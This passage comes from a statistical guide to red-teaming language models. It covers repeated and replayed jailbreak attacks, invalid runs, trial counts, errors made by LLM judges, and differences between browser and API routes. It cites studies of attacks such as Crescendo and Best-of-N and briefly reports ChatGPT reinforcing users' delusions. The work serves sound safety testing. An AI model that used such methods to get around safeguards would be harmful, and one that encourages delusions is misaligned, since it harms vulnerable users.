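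Attacks that take several turns are harder to repeat because the model's first reply will differ from one trial to the next. The tester can resend only her own messages, which repeats the whole attack, but her second message may then respond to something the model didn't write this time. Or she can resend the original conversation, including the model's earlier replies, and let the model generate only the last one. This repeats the final step under the same conditions, but it doesn't measure how likely the conversation is to get that far. Either method can be reasonable, as long as the tester reports which one she used.

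### Exact replay and regenerated attacks

Many automated attacks use a second model to write the prompts, so running the attack again changes both the prompts and the target's responses. If testers replay the saved prompts exactly, only the responses can vary.

The two kinds of repetition can give very different rates. Suppose a fifth of an attacker model's prompts are strong and succeed 90% of the time, while the rest are weak and succeed 5% of the time. A tester who regenerates the prompt for every trial will see a 22% success rate on average. A colleague who replays one successful prompt from her log will see 75% on average, because most successful prompts are strong. Both results are correct, but the 22% measures the attack method, including how often it writes strong prompts, while the 75% measures prompts selected because they worked.

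Exact replay is better for comparing two access routes or two model versions, since the attacker can't be the cause of any difference. However, it provides little evidence about whether an update fixed the underlying weakness. If the saved prompts stop working but regenerated ones still succeed, the update only blocked particular wordings. Regenerating the attack can show whether the weakness remains, but only if the tester keeps the attacker model's version, settings and limit on attempts the same, because a better attacker would also raise the success rate.

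To separate variation in the attacker from variation in the target, the tester can run the attack several times on each goal, save the prompts, and replay each one several times. Differences between replays of the same prompt come from the target, and differences between the prompts' average success rates come mainly from the attacker.

The trial where a search first finds a working prompt shouldn't count towards that prompt's replay rate. An automated search usually stops when something works, so that trial is guaranteed to be a success. If a prompt worked once in the search and then twice in ten replays, the estimate is 2 out of 10, not 3 out of 11.

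### Order, timing and when to stop

If the tester runs all ten trials of the first prompt, then all ten of the second, anything that changes during the session will look like a difference between prompts. It is safer to run every prompt once in random order, then reshuffle the list for each further round. When she compares two models or routes, she should mix their trials in the same way.

She should also spread the trials over several hours and at least a few days. Trials from the same ten minutes share the same server load and whatever version of the model and its filters the company was running, so they tend to resemble one another more than trials from different days. A rate from one sitting may be accurate for that sitting and wrong for the week. (The analysis has to allow for such clusters too.)

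The number of trials, or the rule that decides it, needs to be written down before the first trial. A tester who keeps trying until the prompt works, and then divides one success by the number of attempts, will overestimate p. If p is 10%, the estimate will average about 26%, because an early success raises it far more than a late one can lower it. Stopping early can also distort comparisons between models. A tester who checks for a significant difference at the usual 5% level five times as the data come in, and stops as soon as one appears, will find a difference between two identical models about 14% of the time.

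A fixed number of trials avoids both errors. If successes are so rare that a fixed number might produce none, the tester can instead continue until she has r successes, where r is set in advance and is at least two. If this takes N trials, (r − 1)/(N − 1) is an unbiased estimate of p. She still needs an upper limit on N in case the prompt never works, and if she reaches that limit, she needs a bound of the kind described below.

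### What to do with invalid runs

Some trials fail for technical reasons, such as a time-out, a dropped connection or an overloaded server, and a badly written harness records them as refusals.

Erdem (2026) describes this happening in his own study, *How Reliable Are AI Attackers Against a Fixed Vulnerable Target?* He ran four models 100 times each as automated penetration testers against a deliberately vulnerable server. Of the 1,135 calls to Claude Sonnet 4, 91 returned an overload error from Anthropic's servers. The harness logged each error as a refusal, and the errors cut short 39 of the model's 100 runs. An earlier draft of the paper reported a 42% refusal rate for this model. When Erdem audited the logs, he found the same overload message in all 91 cases and no refusals by the model. The errors had also arrived in about half a second, whereas real replies took two seconds or more.

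All 61 runs that the errors did not cut short ended in full success. The success rate is 61% if the interrupted runs count as failures and 100% if they are left out. Leaving them out also introduces bias, because longer runs make more calls and so are more likely to hit an error, which means the remaining runs tend to be shorter. The errors also clustered in time. On one of the three tasks, the success rate fell from 84% in the first 50 runs to 54% in the last 50. If Erdem had been comparing two versions of the model, one after the other, the overload could have looked like a safety improvement.

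A rule for invalid runs should list the technical events that invalidate a trial, such as overload errors, time-outs and lost connections. The harness should apply the rule whether or not the attack was succeeding. It should then schedule a complete new trial for later, up to a fixed number of retries, because an immediate retry will often meet the same overload. When the tester is testing the product, the list should leave out blocks by the product's content filter, because the filter is one of its safeguards.

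The report should give the number of invalid trials for each model and route. If some trials never produced a valid result, the tester can calculate the success rate twice, first counting them all as failures and then all as successes. In Erdem's case the range would be 61% to 100%, which is too wide to be much use but accurately reflects what those 100 runs established.

### How many trials a claim needs

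Suppose a prompt fails on all 20 trials. If its true success rate p were 13.9%, there would still be a 5% chance of 20 straight failures (0.861²⁰), so the one-sided 95% upper bound on p is 13.9%. After n failures and no successes, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. It takes 299 trials without a success to bring the bound below 1%, and 2,995 to bring it below 0.1%.

The bound applies to whatever the trials sampled. If one prompt fails 20 times, the bound is on that prompt's success probability. Testing 20 prompts once each, drawn at random from a larger population, and seeing them all fail bounds the success rate of a single attempt across that population, but any one of the 20 could still have a high success probability.

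When there are some successes, the tester needs an interval with both a lower and an upper bound. The textbook formula (the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) works badly for small samples. For two successes in ten trials, it gives −5% to 45%, but a success rate can't be negative. The Wilson interval, which both Larsen and Erdem use, avoids this by including only the values of p that would make the observed count unsurprising. It gives 6% to 51% for two successes in ten trials and 13% to 29% for 20 in a hundred. Ten trials can distinguish a prompt that nearly always works from one that hardly ever does, but they can't show much finer differences.

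Comparing two rates takes more trials than most people expect. A common standard is a test at the 5% level that has an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. If the true rates are p₁ and p₂, the number of independent trials needed on each side is approximately

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Distinguishing a 20% attack success rate from a 40% rate takes about 80 trials per side, compared with about 290 for 20% versus 30% and about 1,100 for 20% versus 25%. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference between the rates.

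If the claim is about a population of prompts, 290 independent trials means 290 different prompts tried once each. A tester who tries 29 prompts ten times each also gets 290 outcomes, but they contain much less information about the population.

### More prompts or more repeats

To work out how much less, suppose the tester draws n prompts at random and tries each one m times. Her average rate can differ from the true one-shot rate for two reasons. She may have drawn prompts that are easier or harder than average, and each prompt may have succeeded more or less often in its m trials than it would in the long run.

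Let B be the variance of p between prompts. On a prompt with success probability p, a single trial has variance p(1 − p), and W is the average of this quantity over all prompts. The average of m trials on one randomly drawn prompt then has variance B + W/m, because repeating a prompt reduces its luck but doesn't change which prompt it is. Averaging over n independent prompts divides the whole expression by n:

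variance = B/n + W/(nm)

The standard error is the square root of this. B and W add up to the variance of a single trial on a random prompt, which is p(1 − p) for a one-shot rate p. For example, a one-shot rate of 30% gives a variance of 0.21, which could split into B = 0.15 and W = 0.06. The last column of the table omits the B term, for claims about only the prompts on the list.

| Prompts | Trials per prompt | Total trials | Standard error, all prompts of this kind | Standard error, these prompts only |
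|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 50 | 6.5 points | 3.5 points |
| 50 | 10 | 500 | 5.6 points | 1.1 points |
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.0 points | 1.1 points |

Running ten times as many trials on the same 50 prompts barely improves the estimate for the population. Even unlimited repeats would leave the standard error at 5.5 points, because the B/n term doesn't depend on m. Running the same 500 trials on 500 different prompts would cut the standard error to 2.0 points. With these values, the 290 trials from the tester who tried 29 prompts ten times each are equivalent to about 39 independent trials.

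For a fixed total number of trials, running one trial per prompt gives a standard error for the one-shot rate at least as small as any other split. The advantage depends on how much the prompts differ. In set A from the previous section, where every prompt had p = 0.2, B is zero and a repeat reduces the standard error as much as a new prompt does. In set B, where every prompt either always worked or never did, W is zero and repeats don't reduce the standard error at all.

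New prompts cost money, though, especially if an expert has to write them. If a new prompt costs as much as c trials, the most efficient number of trials per prompt is the square root of cW/B. With the values above, that is two when c is 10 and about six when c is 100.

The tester sometimes needs repeats whatever the formula recommends. A claim that one particular prompt works, or works reliably, requires trials of that prompt. Measuring the any-of-k and all-of-k rates takes at least k trials per prompt, unless she extrapolates. When two teams use the same published list to find out whether a model's rate on it has changed, the choice of prompts is no longer a source of error, so repeats count in full, as the last column of the table shows.

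She also needs some repeats to estimate B and W. Two trials per prompt are enough for a first estimate, since W is half the share of prompts whose two trials disagree. If W is 0.06, about 12% of the prompts will succeed once and fail once. Trying 250 prompts twice gives a standard error of 2.7 points for the population, compared with 2.0 for 500 prompts tried once. The larger error is usually worth accepting in a first test of an unfamiliar model, because one trial per prompt can't show whether a success would happen again.

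## Checking that the judge is not the source of the variation

When a prompt succeeds on one trial and fails on the next, the model may have given two similar answers that the judge scored differently. A judge can be random, giving different verdicts on the same response. It can also be biased, making more mistakes on some models, access routes or attack methods than on others, even if its verdicts are perfectly consistent. Extra trials average out the randomness in individual verdicts but do not change the judge's error rates.

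### Random verdicts

A language model acting as a judge samples its verdict like any other reply, so at temperatures above 0 it may call a borderline response harmful on one reading and safe on the next. *The Great Pretender* (Monteuuis, Chen and Petit, 2026) measured how much this inconsistency affects success rates. The study ran four automated attacks against five open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Two versions of Llama Guard 3, a model trained to classify unsafe text, then judged each response up to ten times. A response counted as a success only if every verdict was "harmful", which is the all-of-k rule applied to verdicts instead of trials.

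With the judge at temperature 0, success rates were the same whether the rule required one verdict or ten. At a judge temperature of 0.5, requiring ten verdicts lowered the rate by 12 to 24 percentage points, depending on the attack, model and judge. Judge temperature had the largest effect on an attack called Crescendo. Under the ten-verdict rule, its success rate was 86% with the judge at temperature 0 and 32% at temperature 1.

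This is good evidence that the judges were unstable at higher temperatures, but it doesn't show that a single verdict overstates an attack's success, as Monteuuis and colleagues conclude. The share of responses judged harmful in all k verdicts can't rise as k grows, so any randomness in the judge will lower it, whether the lost successes were false or genuine. For example, if a judge at temperature 1 repeats its earlier "harmful" verdict 91% of the time, all ten verdicts will be "harmful" only 39% of the time (0.91¹⁰), which would lower the success rate from 86% to about 33%. A majority vote over the same ten verdicts would leave the rate close to 86%.

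Some of the paper's figures are also inconsistent. Monteuuis and colleagues write in their introduction that a higher judge temperature inflates the single-verdict rate by up to 54 points, but in their results the 54-point change is a fall and occurs at ten verdicts, not one. They also mention an evaluation set of ten prompts, where one changed verdict moves the rate by ten points, but their appendix calculates confidence intervals as if there were 1,000 prompts. If ten is the right number, those intervals are about ten times too narrow.

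A tester should run the judge at temperature 0 if the provider allows it, and otherwise take the majority of an odd number of verdicts. Commercial models differ in how much their replies still vary at temperature 0. When Monteuuis and colleagues sent 20 harmless questions ten times each, replies matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 58.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A one-word verdict should vary less than a full reply, but a tester can easily check by judging a few hundred saved responses twice and counting the verdicts that change.

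### How judge errors change a success rate

Two numbers describe a judge's mistakes. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of genuine successes that the judge counts as successes. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of genuine failures that it wrongly counts as successes. If a is the true success rate, genuine successes make up a share a of the responses, and the judge counts a fraction TPR of them. Genuine failures make up the remaining 1 − a, and the judge counts a fraction FPR of those. The rate it reports will therefore average

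expected rate = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to show how two equally vulnerable models can get different scores. Both models comply half the time (a = 0.5), and the judge labels 80% of each model's responses correctly. Its TPR and FPR are 0.90 and 0.30 on model A, and 0.76 and 0.16 on model B. The table shows the expected counts for 1,000 responses from each model.

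| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine successes counted as successes | 450 of 500 | 380 of 500 |
| Genuine failures counted as successes | 150 of 500 | 80 of 500 |
| Correct verdicts | 800 of 1,000 | 800 of 1,000 |
| Reported success rate | 60% | 46% |

Model B appears safer by 14 percentage points. With 1,000 independent trials on each model, that gap is about six standard errors, so it would pass a significance test even though the models don't differ in safety. The judge's overall accuracy doesn't reveal the problem either, because it is the same for both models.

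Judges can err more on one model than on another for several reasons. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which both judges often mistook Claude 2.1's unusual style of safe response for compliance, but rarely made this mistake with other models. Some judges favour text from their own model. The attack method can also matter, since adding nonsense strings to a prompt may produce confused replies that a judge mistakes for harmful ones. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, three of the eight models gave fewer unsafe responses under attack than to the plain requests, and the benchmark's documentation lists the judge's behaviour among the possible causes.

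Judge errors distort the results even if they are equally common on every model. A judge with model A's error rates would give a success rate of about 31% for a model that truly complies 1% of the time, and nearly all of those successes would be false. It would also shrink every difference between models to 60% of its true size (TPR − FPR), so detecting a given difference would take nearly three times as many trials.

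False positives are the main problem for any-of-k rates because each extra attempt gives the judge another chance to make one. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of refusals, independently each time, a model that never complies will have an any-of-100 rate of 63%. For all-of-k rates, the main problem is missed successes, since a prompt that works every time will pass an all-of-10 test only 35% of the time if the judge misses one success in ten.

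### Correcting the rate

Solving the formula for a gives a correction:

a = (rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For model A this is (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60, and for model B it is (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60. Both equal 0.50, the true rate. Rogan and Gladen published the method in 1978, and epidemiologists have long used it for diagnostic tests, which make the same two kinds of error. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it works only if the TPR is higher than the FPR. It becomes unstable when the two are close, which can happen even with a highly accurate judge. A judge that never flags anything is 99% accurate on a model that complies 1% of the time, but its TPR and FPR are both zero.

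In practice the tester has to estimate both error rates from responses that people have labelled, and this adds uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the approximate variance of the corrected rate:

variance = [rate × (1 − rate)/n + (1 − a)² × FPR × (1 − FPR)/m₀ + a² × TPR × (1 − TPR)/m₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

Here n is the number of responses the judge scored, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of genuine failures and genuine successes in the human-labelled sample. The first term is the sampling error, and the other two come from uncertainty in the judge's estimated error rates. Dividing by (TPR − FPR)² enlarges all three.

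Suppose the tester has 1,000 independent trials on model A and human labels for 100 failures and 100 successes. The corrected rate is 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 40% to 60%. Without the correction, she would report 60%, with an interval of 57% to 63%, which looks more precise but excludes the true value. Running more trials helps only up to a point because extra automated verdicts shrink only the first term, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains. Even with unlimited verdicts, the 200 labels would leave a margin of about 9 points either way. Reducing that margin to 5 points would take about 320 labels of each kind.

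The tester needs to measure the judge's errors separately for each model. If she corrected model B's rate with model A's error rates, she would get (0.46 − 0.30)/0.60, or 27%, compared with 50% for model A. The false gap between the models would grow from 14 points to 23.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this. When Mistral Large judged answers to biology exam questions, TPR − FPR was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. In one comparison, sharing the error rates between models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. In simulations, once the judge's quality differed enough between models, the shared correction was worse than no correction. The judge was grading answers as right or wrong, not identifying jailbreaks, but the formula is the same.

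If the tester draws her labelled sample from the responses she is measuring, she can use a more direct estimate. She picks responses at random from those the judge flagged and, separately, from those it didn't, and has people label both groups. Then

a = rate × (share of flagged responses that are genuine) + (1 − rate) × (share of unflagged responses that are genuine)

On model A, 75% of the flagged responses are genuine successes, and so are 12.5% of the unflagged ones. The estimated success rate is therefore 0.60 × 0.75 + 0.40 × 0.125, or 50%. With 100 labels from each group, the margin of error is about 6 points, compared with 10 for the earlier formula with the same number of labels. This method requires a new sample for every model and route, but she needs one anyway to find out whether the judge's errors differ between them.

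### How judges compare with human labels

In recent tests against human labels, judges have often made far more errors in one direction than the other. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared a judge with human annotators on 1,148 responses. The judge put the success rate at 47.7%, while the annotators put it at 30.1%. The judge counted 212 refusals as compliance and only 10 cases of compliance as refusals. These counts imply a TPR of about 97% and an FPR of about 26%. The judge was right 81% of the time, about as often as the judge in the invented example, and almost all its mistakes made the models look more vulnerable.

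Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, tested how much results change when only the judge changes. They used Garak, an open-source program that sends attack prompts to a model and scores the replies, mostly with fixed rules such as searches for certain phrases. They ran 25 categories of attack against three models, saved about 23,000 prompts and responses, and had a language model, Grok 4.1, judge the same responses. Grok's verdicts differed from Garak's on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six of them.

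In a category called Misleading, the two judges disagreed on 97% of responses. They must have been applying nearly opposite criteria, since two judges flipping coins would agree half the time. Garak's rules always give the same verdict on the same text, so judging each response twice would not have revealed the problem.

Erez and colleagues used a third model, GPT-5.2, as a reference to estimate which judge was right. Across the 22 categories, Garak's own scoring matched the reference 72% of the time and Grok 89%, though Garak's scoring did better than Grok in four categories. A majority vote of three language models reached 88%, slightly below Grok alone. These figures measure agreement with another language model, which may share some of Grok's mistakes. The only human check was by the paper's first author, who labelled 200 responses and agreed with GPT-5.2 on 93% of them.

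Erez and colleagues also report that success rates can vary by up to ±33% depending on the judge. They set each category's margin to the share of responses on which Grok and GPT-5.2 disagreed. The rate would be wrong by that much only if every disagreement went in the same direction, so the margin is closer to a worst case than to a typical error.

Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, collected 6,642 human labels on responses from four open models under five attacks. They conclude that judges do little better than chance. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy on responses to plain harmful requests ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for a larger Gemma model. But *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) found that the HarmBench judge agreed with human labels 82% of the time.

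The selection of responses probably explains much of this gap. To save effort, Schwinn and colleagues labelled only responses that another automated judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. For the accuracy test, they balanced the sample so that half the responses were actually harmful. StrongREJECT would score exactly 50% on such a sample, and any judge that makes similar mistakes would score close to that. Their result shows that judges perform poorly on responses that other judges misclassify, but it doesn't measure accuracy across all of a model's responses.

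Two of their other findings matter more for testers. In several types of request, the judges were nearly unanimous and still wrong, so agreement among judges is weak evidence that they are right. Also, Best-of-N, an attack that can sample up to 10,000 responses per request, had the highest success rate on one model before correction and the lowest afterwards, as one would expect if false positives accumulate over many attempts. However, the corrected rates are probably too low, because Schwinn and colleagues calculated them by multiplying the original rates by the share of flagged responses that were genuine. This leaves out the successes that the judge missed, which are the second term of the direct estimate above.

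Judge errors also differ between models. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn attacks, compared two judges with human labels on five models. A GPT judge agreed with people much less on DeepSeek and Qwen3 than on the others. Two newer judges produced success rates for DeepSeek-7B and Qwen3-8B that differed by about 30%. A comparison between one of these models and a model that is easier to judge could therefore depend mostly on which judge the tester picked.

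A judge's errors don't always change a study's conclusions. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (2026) compared four versions of an image-based attack and used 250 human labels across all four to check whether the judge's errors depended on the version, which is the right check for a comparison. People and the judge agreed on 80% of the labelled responses. The sample deliberately included many borderline cases, so the analysis weighted the results to represent the full set. Switching to human labels changed the four success rates by −3.4 to +7.2 percentage points and left the main rankings unchanged. But with one annotator and about 60 labels per version, the study can't rule out small differences in the judge's errors between versions.

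A pass mark can make the judge's errors matter more. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds on more than 75% of requests in at least one risk area, such as chemical weapons. If a judge missed a quarter of successes and made no other mistakes, a jailbreak that worked every time would score 75% and not count as universal. Timm and colleagues checked their judge against human labels and report its error rates for each model and risk area, so readers can assess whether this could have happened.

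### A procedure for checking the judge

The tester first has to write down what counts as a success, because a judge's error rates can only be measured against a standard. Schwinn and colleagues counted partial compliance as harmful, along with instructions that wouldn't work. A team that cares only about usable instructions would label many of the same responses differently, so the same judge would have a different false positive rate.

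She then keeps the judge constant by fixing the exact version of the judge model, its instructions, its temperature and the length at which it cuts off long responses. She also decides whether the judge sees the original harmful request or the attack's rewritten version. Naming the judging method isn't enough, because a method's performance can change with the model that runs it. For this reason, *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026), which compared six methods, gave the same underlying model to all five that rely on a general-purpose model.

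During the test she saves every response in full, then judges them all together at the end, in random order with models and routes mixed. If the provider withdraws the judge or she finds a better one, she runs the new judge on all the saved responses, including those from earlier model versions. If she instead compared last year's verdicts from one judge with this year's from another, she couldn't tell a change in the model from a change in the judge.

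Next she draws a sample for human labelling from every combination of model and route, including some responses the judge flagged and some it didn't. With two models and two routes, 200 labels per combination makes 800 in total. If that is too many, a smaller sample from every combination is better than a large sample from one, because labels from a single combination can't show whether the judge's errors differ between combinations.

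The labellers shouldn't know the model, the route, the attack or the judge's verdict. Someone who expects the browser version to be weaker may read its borderline answers less charitably. Text copied from a web page can reveal the route, because it may include headings, buttons or a filter notice that an API response lacks. The tester should convert everything to plain text in one layout and replace any model names. She should keep the wording of a filter notice, because it may show that the product blocked the request. A second person should independently label part of the sample to show how much people agree on the criterion.

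She uses the labels to calculate the TPR and FPR for each model and route, then corrects each success rate separately. A corrected rate below zero can occur by chance when the true rate is near zero, but it can also mean that the labelled sample contained a larger share of difficult cases than the full set, which makes the estimated FPR too high.

For a well-defended model, most of the human effort should go into checking the responses that the judge marked as refusals. If the judge flags 20 responses out of 1,000 as successes, people can read all 20 and remove the false positives. The other 980 may still contain successes that the judge missed. If people read a random 300 of them and find none, the 95% upper bound on the share of missed successes is 1%, or about ten responses, which is half as many as the judge flagged.

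## Comparing browser, raw HTTP and programmatic access

In the invented case, the tester's prompt worked once on a company's chat page and failed twice through its API. Suppose she repeats the comparison with enough trials and a judge she has checked, and the success rates still differ. The cause could be a safeguard the company built into only one of the products, or a setting in her own script. To tell which, she has to know what happens to a prompt on each route.

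### The path from tester to model

When she types a prompt into the chat page, her browser sends it to the company's servers along with information about her account and session. A filter may check the prompt first. The servers then assemble the text the model will read. It usually begins with a system prompt she can't see and may include her custom instructions, notes a memory feature saved from earlier chats, and the conversation so far. A router, software that picks a model for each request, may send this text to a different model from the one named on the page. The model may search the web before it answers. A second filter may then block the answer or replace it with a notice.

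Much of what a red-teamer encounters depends on her account and location. Companies can offer different models and safeguards to free and paying users or to users in different countries, and they can quietly test a new version on some accounts.

HTTP is the protocol that browsers and other programs use to exchange requests and responses over the web. To use an API directly, the tester writes an HTTP request herself. She sends it to an address, called an endpoint, with a key that identifies her account and a body that lists the model, the messages and any settings. The body contains everything she asks for, but the provider still fills in any settings she left out and converts the messages into tokens, using a template that marks who is speaking. It may also apply its own filters.

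A software library, such as OpenAI's Python package, builds the same kind of request from a few lines of code. It can also add default settings, wrap the prompt in a template or resend a failed request.

| | Browser | Raw HTTP | Library |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions before the prompt | Hidden system prompt, custom instructions | Those in the request, plus any the provider adds | As for HTTP, plus any template in the library |
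| Earlier conversation | Current chat, and memory if it is on | Only the messages in the request | As for HTTP, unless the library keeps a history |
| Model | User's choice or a router's | Snapshot or alias in the request | As for HTTP, or the library's default |
| Temperature and similar settings | Company's choice, often undisclosed | Those in the request, or the provider's defaults | As for HTTP, or the library's defaults |
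| Tools such as web search | May run automatically | Usually none unless requested | As for HTTP, plus any the library adds |
| Filters | Product's input and output filters | Provider's API filters, if any | As for HTTP, plus any in the library |
| Failed requests | Error on the page | Tester decides | Library may retry automatically |

Automatic retries can bias a measured success rate. Suppose a model complies in 20% of its replies, and half of the compliant replies are so long that they exceed the client library's time limit. The library discards them and resends the request until a reply arrives in time. For every 100 replies the model writes, 80 refusals and 10 compliant answers arrive in time, so the tester measures a success rate of 11%.

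### Brokers and rival endpoints

Many testers reach models through a broker such as OpenRouter, or through a cloud service that hosts other companies' models, such as Amazon Bedrock or Microsoft Azure. Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026), in *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, asked models to rate the credibility of a pseudo-scientific claim from 0 to 100. They stopped using OpenRouter after scores obtained through it differed from those obtained through the providers' own APIs by up to 10 points. That difference is large, since several of the models gave the same score on every run through the providers' APIs. A study that uses a broker should at least identify it. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) names its broker, the version of its Python library and the endpoint it used for each type of model.

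One provider may also offer the same model through several endpoints. *OpenAI Responses API changes models' behavior*, a post by AI safety researchers, describes a model they had fine-tuned (trained further on their own examples) to write ungrammatical English. Almost 90% of its answers contained grammatical errors through OpenAI's older Chat Completions endpoint, and about 10% did through the newer Responses endpoint. The researchers first thought the training had failed, because OpenAI's test page had switched to the newer endpoint by default.

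The researchers suspect that the two endpoints mark the user's text with different special tokens, and that the model had learned to write badly only after the older ones. Only OpenAI could confirm this. The researchers saw smaller differences in some of their other fine-tuned models and suspected, without checking, that ordinary models were unaffected. But a reader replied that GPT-4o mini, without fine-tuning, gave a one-word verdict through one endpoint and detailed reasoning through the other. A gap of 80 points is probably rare, but "through the API" is still too vague if the provider has two endpoints that can behave this differently.

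### A control with identical requests

Before interpreting a gap between the browser and the API, the tester needs to know how large a gap to expect between two routes that should behave the same. Comparing a library with raw HTTP can provide this control. She has the library log the exact body of each request, then sends the same body to the same endpoint with a plain HTTP tool. The provider receives the same request either way, so each prompt should have the same success probability on both routes. Any difference between the two success rates is due to chance or a fault in the harness.

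The formulas for repeated trials show how much difference to expect from chance. Both routes use the same prompts, so only W, the variation within prompts, matters here. With n prompts and m trials per prompt on each route, the standard error of the difference is

√(2W/(nm))

For 100 prompts, ten trials each and the earlier value of W = 0.06, the standard error of the difference is 1.1 percentage points. About 95% of such comparisons should show a gap of no more than 2.1 points. A tester who sees a gap of six points should look for a fault.

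She can start by comparing the two request bodies character by character, which costs nothing. The library may have added a reply-length limit that cuts off an answer before the part the judge would count, or it may have labelled the prompt as a system message. If the bodies match, the fault is probably in how the harness handles replies, such as how it retries requests or records time-outs.

Once she has fixed any faults, the gap that remains is the noise floor. One comparison isn't enough to estimate it, because two noisy rates can agree by luck. If she ran ten sessions over several days, the typical size of the ten differences would be a better estimate. That figure may be larger than the formula predicts if trials in the same session tend to resemble one another.

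The control can't detect problems that affect both routes equally. If the judge misclassifies refusals, or the provider changes the model behind an alias halfway through, the results from raw HTTP and the library will still match.

### Moving one layer at a time towards the browser

Once the tester knows the noise floor, she can change the API setup step by step until it resembles the chat page as closely as possible. She uses the same prompts at every step and interleaves the trials of neighbouring steps.

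| Step | Setup | What changes from the step before |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raw HTTP, prompt only | (starting point) |
| 2 | Library, identical request body | The harness only |
| 3 | API with the product's system prompt, if public | Instructions |
| 4 | Also the product's temperature and reasoning settings, if known | Generation settings |
| 5 | Also web search and similar tools | Tools |
| 6 | Chat page, new conversation, memory off | Everything the company hasn't disclosed |
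| 7 | Chat page, memory on | Personal context |

A change in the success rate between steps 2 and 3 points to the system prompt, and a change between steps 5 and 6 means that something hidden affects the rate. The order of the steps can affect the result, because one layer may change the effect of another. For example, a system prompt that tells the model to search the web does little until the model has a search tool. If the success rate changes a lot at one step, the tester should go back to the step 1 setup and add only what that step introduced.

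Step 3 is possible only for some products. Anthropic and xAI publish the system prompts of their chat products, but Meta and OpenAI do not, according to *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps* (Cantor, Huang and colleagues, 2026).

*API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compared the browser and API versions of seven ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini systems on nine benchmarks. The benchmarks covered general ability, factual knowledge, social bias and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), but not jailbreaks. The researchers asked every question five times on each route. For each question, they waited until every browser and API session was ready, then submitted it to all of them within seconds, so that a model update was unlikely to affect only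 one route.

The API versions scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. Two runs of the same question also agreed more often through the API, 96.9% of the time compared with 94.8% in the browser. W is half the rate of disagreement, so it was about 1.6% for the API and 2.6% for the browser. On questions like these, a tester would need about two-thirds more trials in the browser to measure a rate on a fixed list with the same precision. A control that compares two random halves of the browser trials is therefore worth running too.

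Wang and colleagues then tried to reproduce the browser's behaviour through the API by adding publicly circulating system prompts, which might have been incomplete or out of date. This lowered the consistency of the API's answers to 95.4%, close to the browser's, but the average gap between browser and API scores, ignoring direction, barely changed, from 6.5 points to 6.4. Their results table implies a starting gap of about 3.8 points for the same systems, so they may have averaged over individual questions. Changing the temperature and a related sampling setting did not significantly affect accuracy on the two benchmarks they tried. Changing the amount of reasoning mattered for one model on one benchmark.

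### What the tester can't see or may not do

No outsider can inspect the main remaining possible explanations. Wang and colleagues list the exact model version, how requests are routed, the software that runs the model and any filtering before the answer reaches the page. They couldn't confirm that a chat page and its matching API name used the same version, so part of the gap they found may be a difference between models.

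A tester who finds a gap at step 6 should therefore describe it as a difference between a product and an API configuration. She needs further evidence, such as a visible notice on the page, to say that a filter caused it. She should also decide in advance how to score an answer that appears and then vanishes. If she is measuring what a user could obtain, any text that was readable on screen counts.

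Running many trials is also harder in a browser. Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, tried to automate their prompts, but the chat pages did not accept automated queries, so they entered every prompt by hand. Wang and colleagues automated theirs at no more than 150 queries in three hours, and at that rate a thousand trials take 20 hours. They warn that a platform's terms of service may forbid automation even for research, so a tester should read the terms first. If the terms rule it out, she can ask the company for permission or plan a smaller test by hand.

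Running extra API trials does little to make up for a small browser sample. With 100 independent trials each through the browser and the API, and success rates near 30%, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of 6.5 percentage points. Even an unlimited number of API trials would reduce it only to 4.6 points, because they don't reduce the uncertainty in the browser's rate.

### Long conversations with ChatGPT

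Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, compared the chat interface with the API in long conversations. The team, based mostly at Princeton, wanted to know how often ChatGPT encourages a user who is drifting into delusions or conspiracy theories, and wrote no jailbreaks. Another model, Kimi K2, played the user. For each of 14 opening messages, it held one 20-turn conversation with each model (GPT-4o and GPT-5) through each route, making 56 conversations in all.

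Two research assistants graded every reply for four negative behaviours, such as reinforcing a delusion, and four positive ones, such as suggesting professional help. The scores below combine how often a behaviour occurred with how strong it was. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Model and route | Negative behaviours | Positive behaviours |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, API | 12.70 (1.48) | 0.29 (0.07) |
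| GPT-4o, chat | 7.40 (1.33) | 2.39 (0.72) |
| GPT-5, API | 1.95 (0.65) | 5.05 (0.80) |
| GPT-5, chat | 2.26 (0.42) | 3.22 (0.66) |

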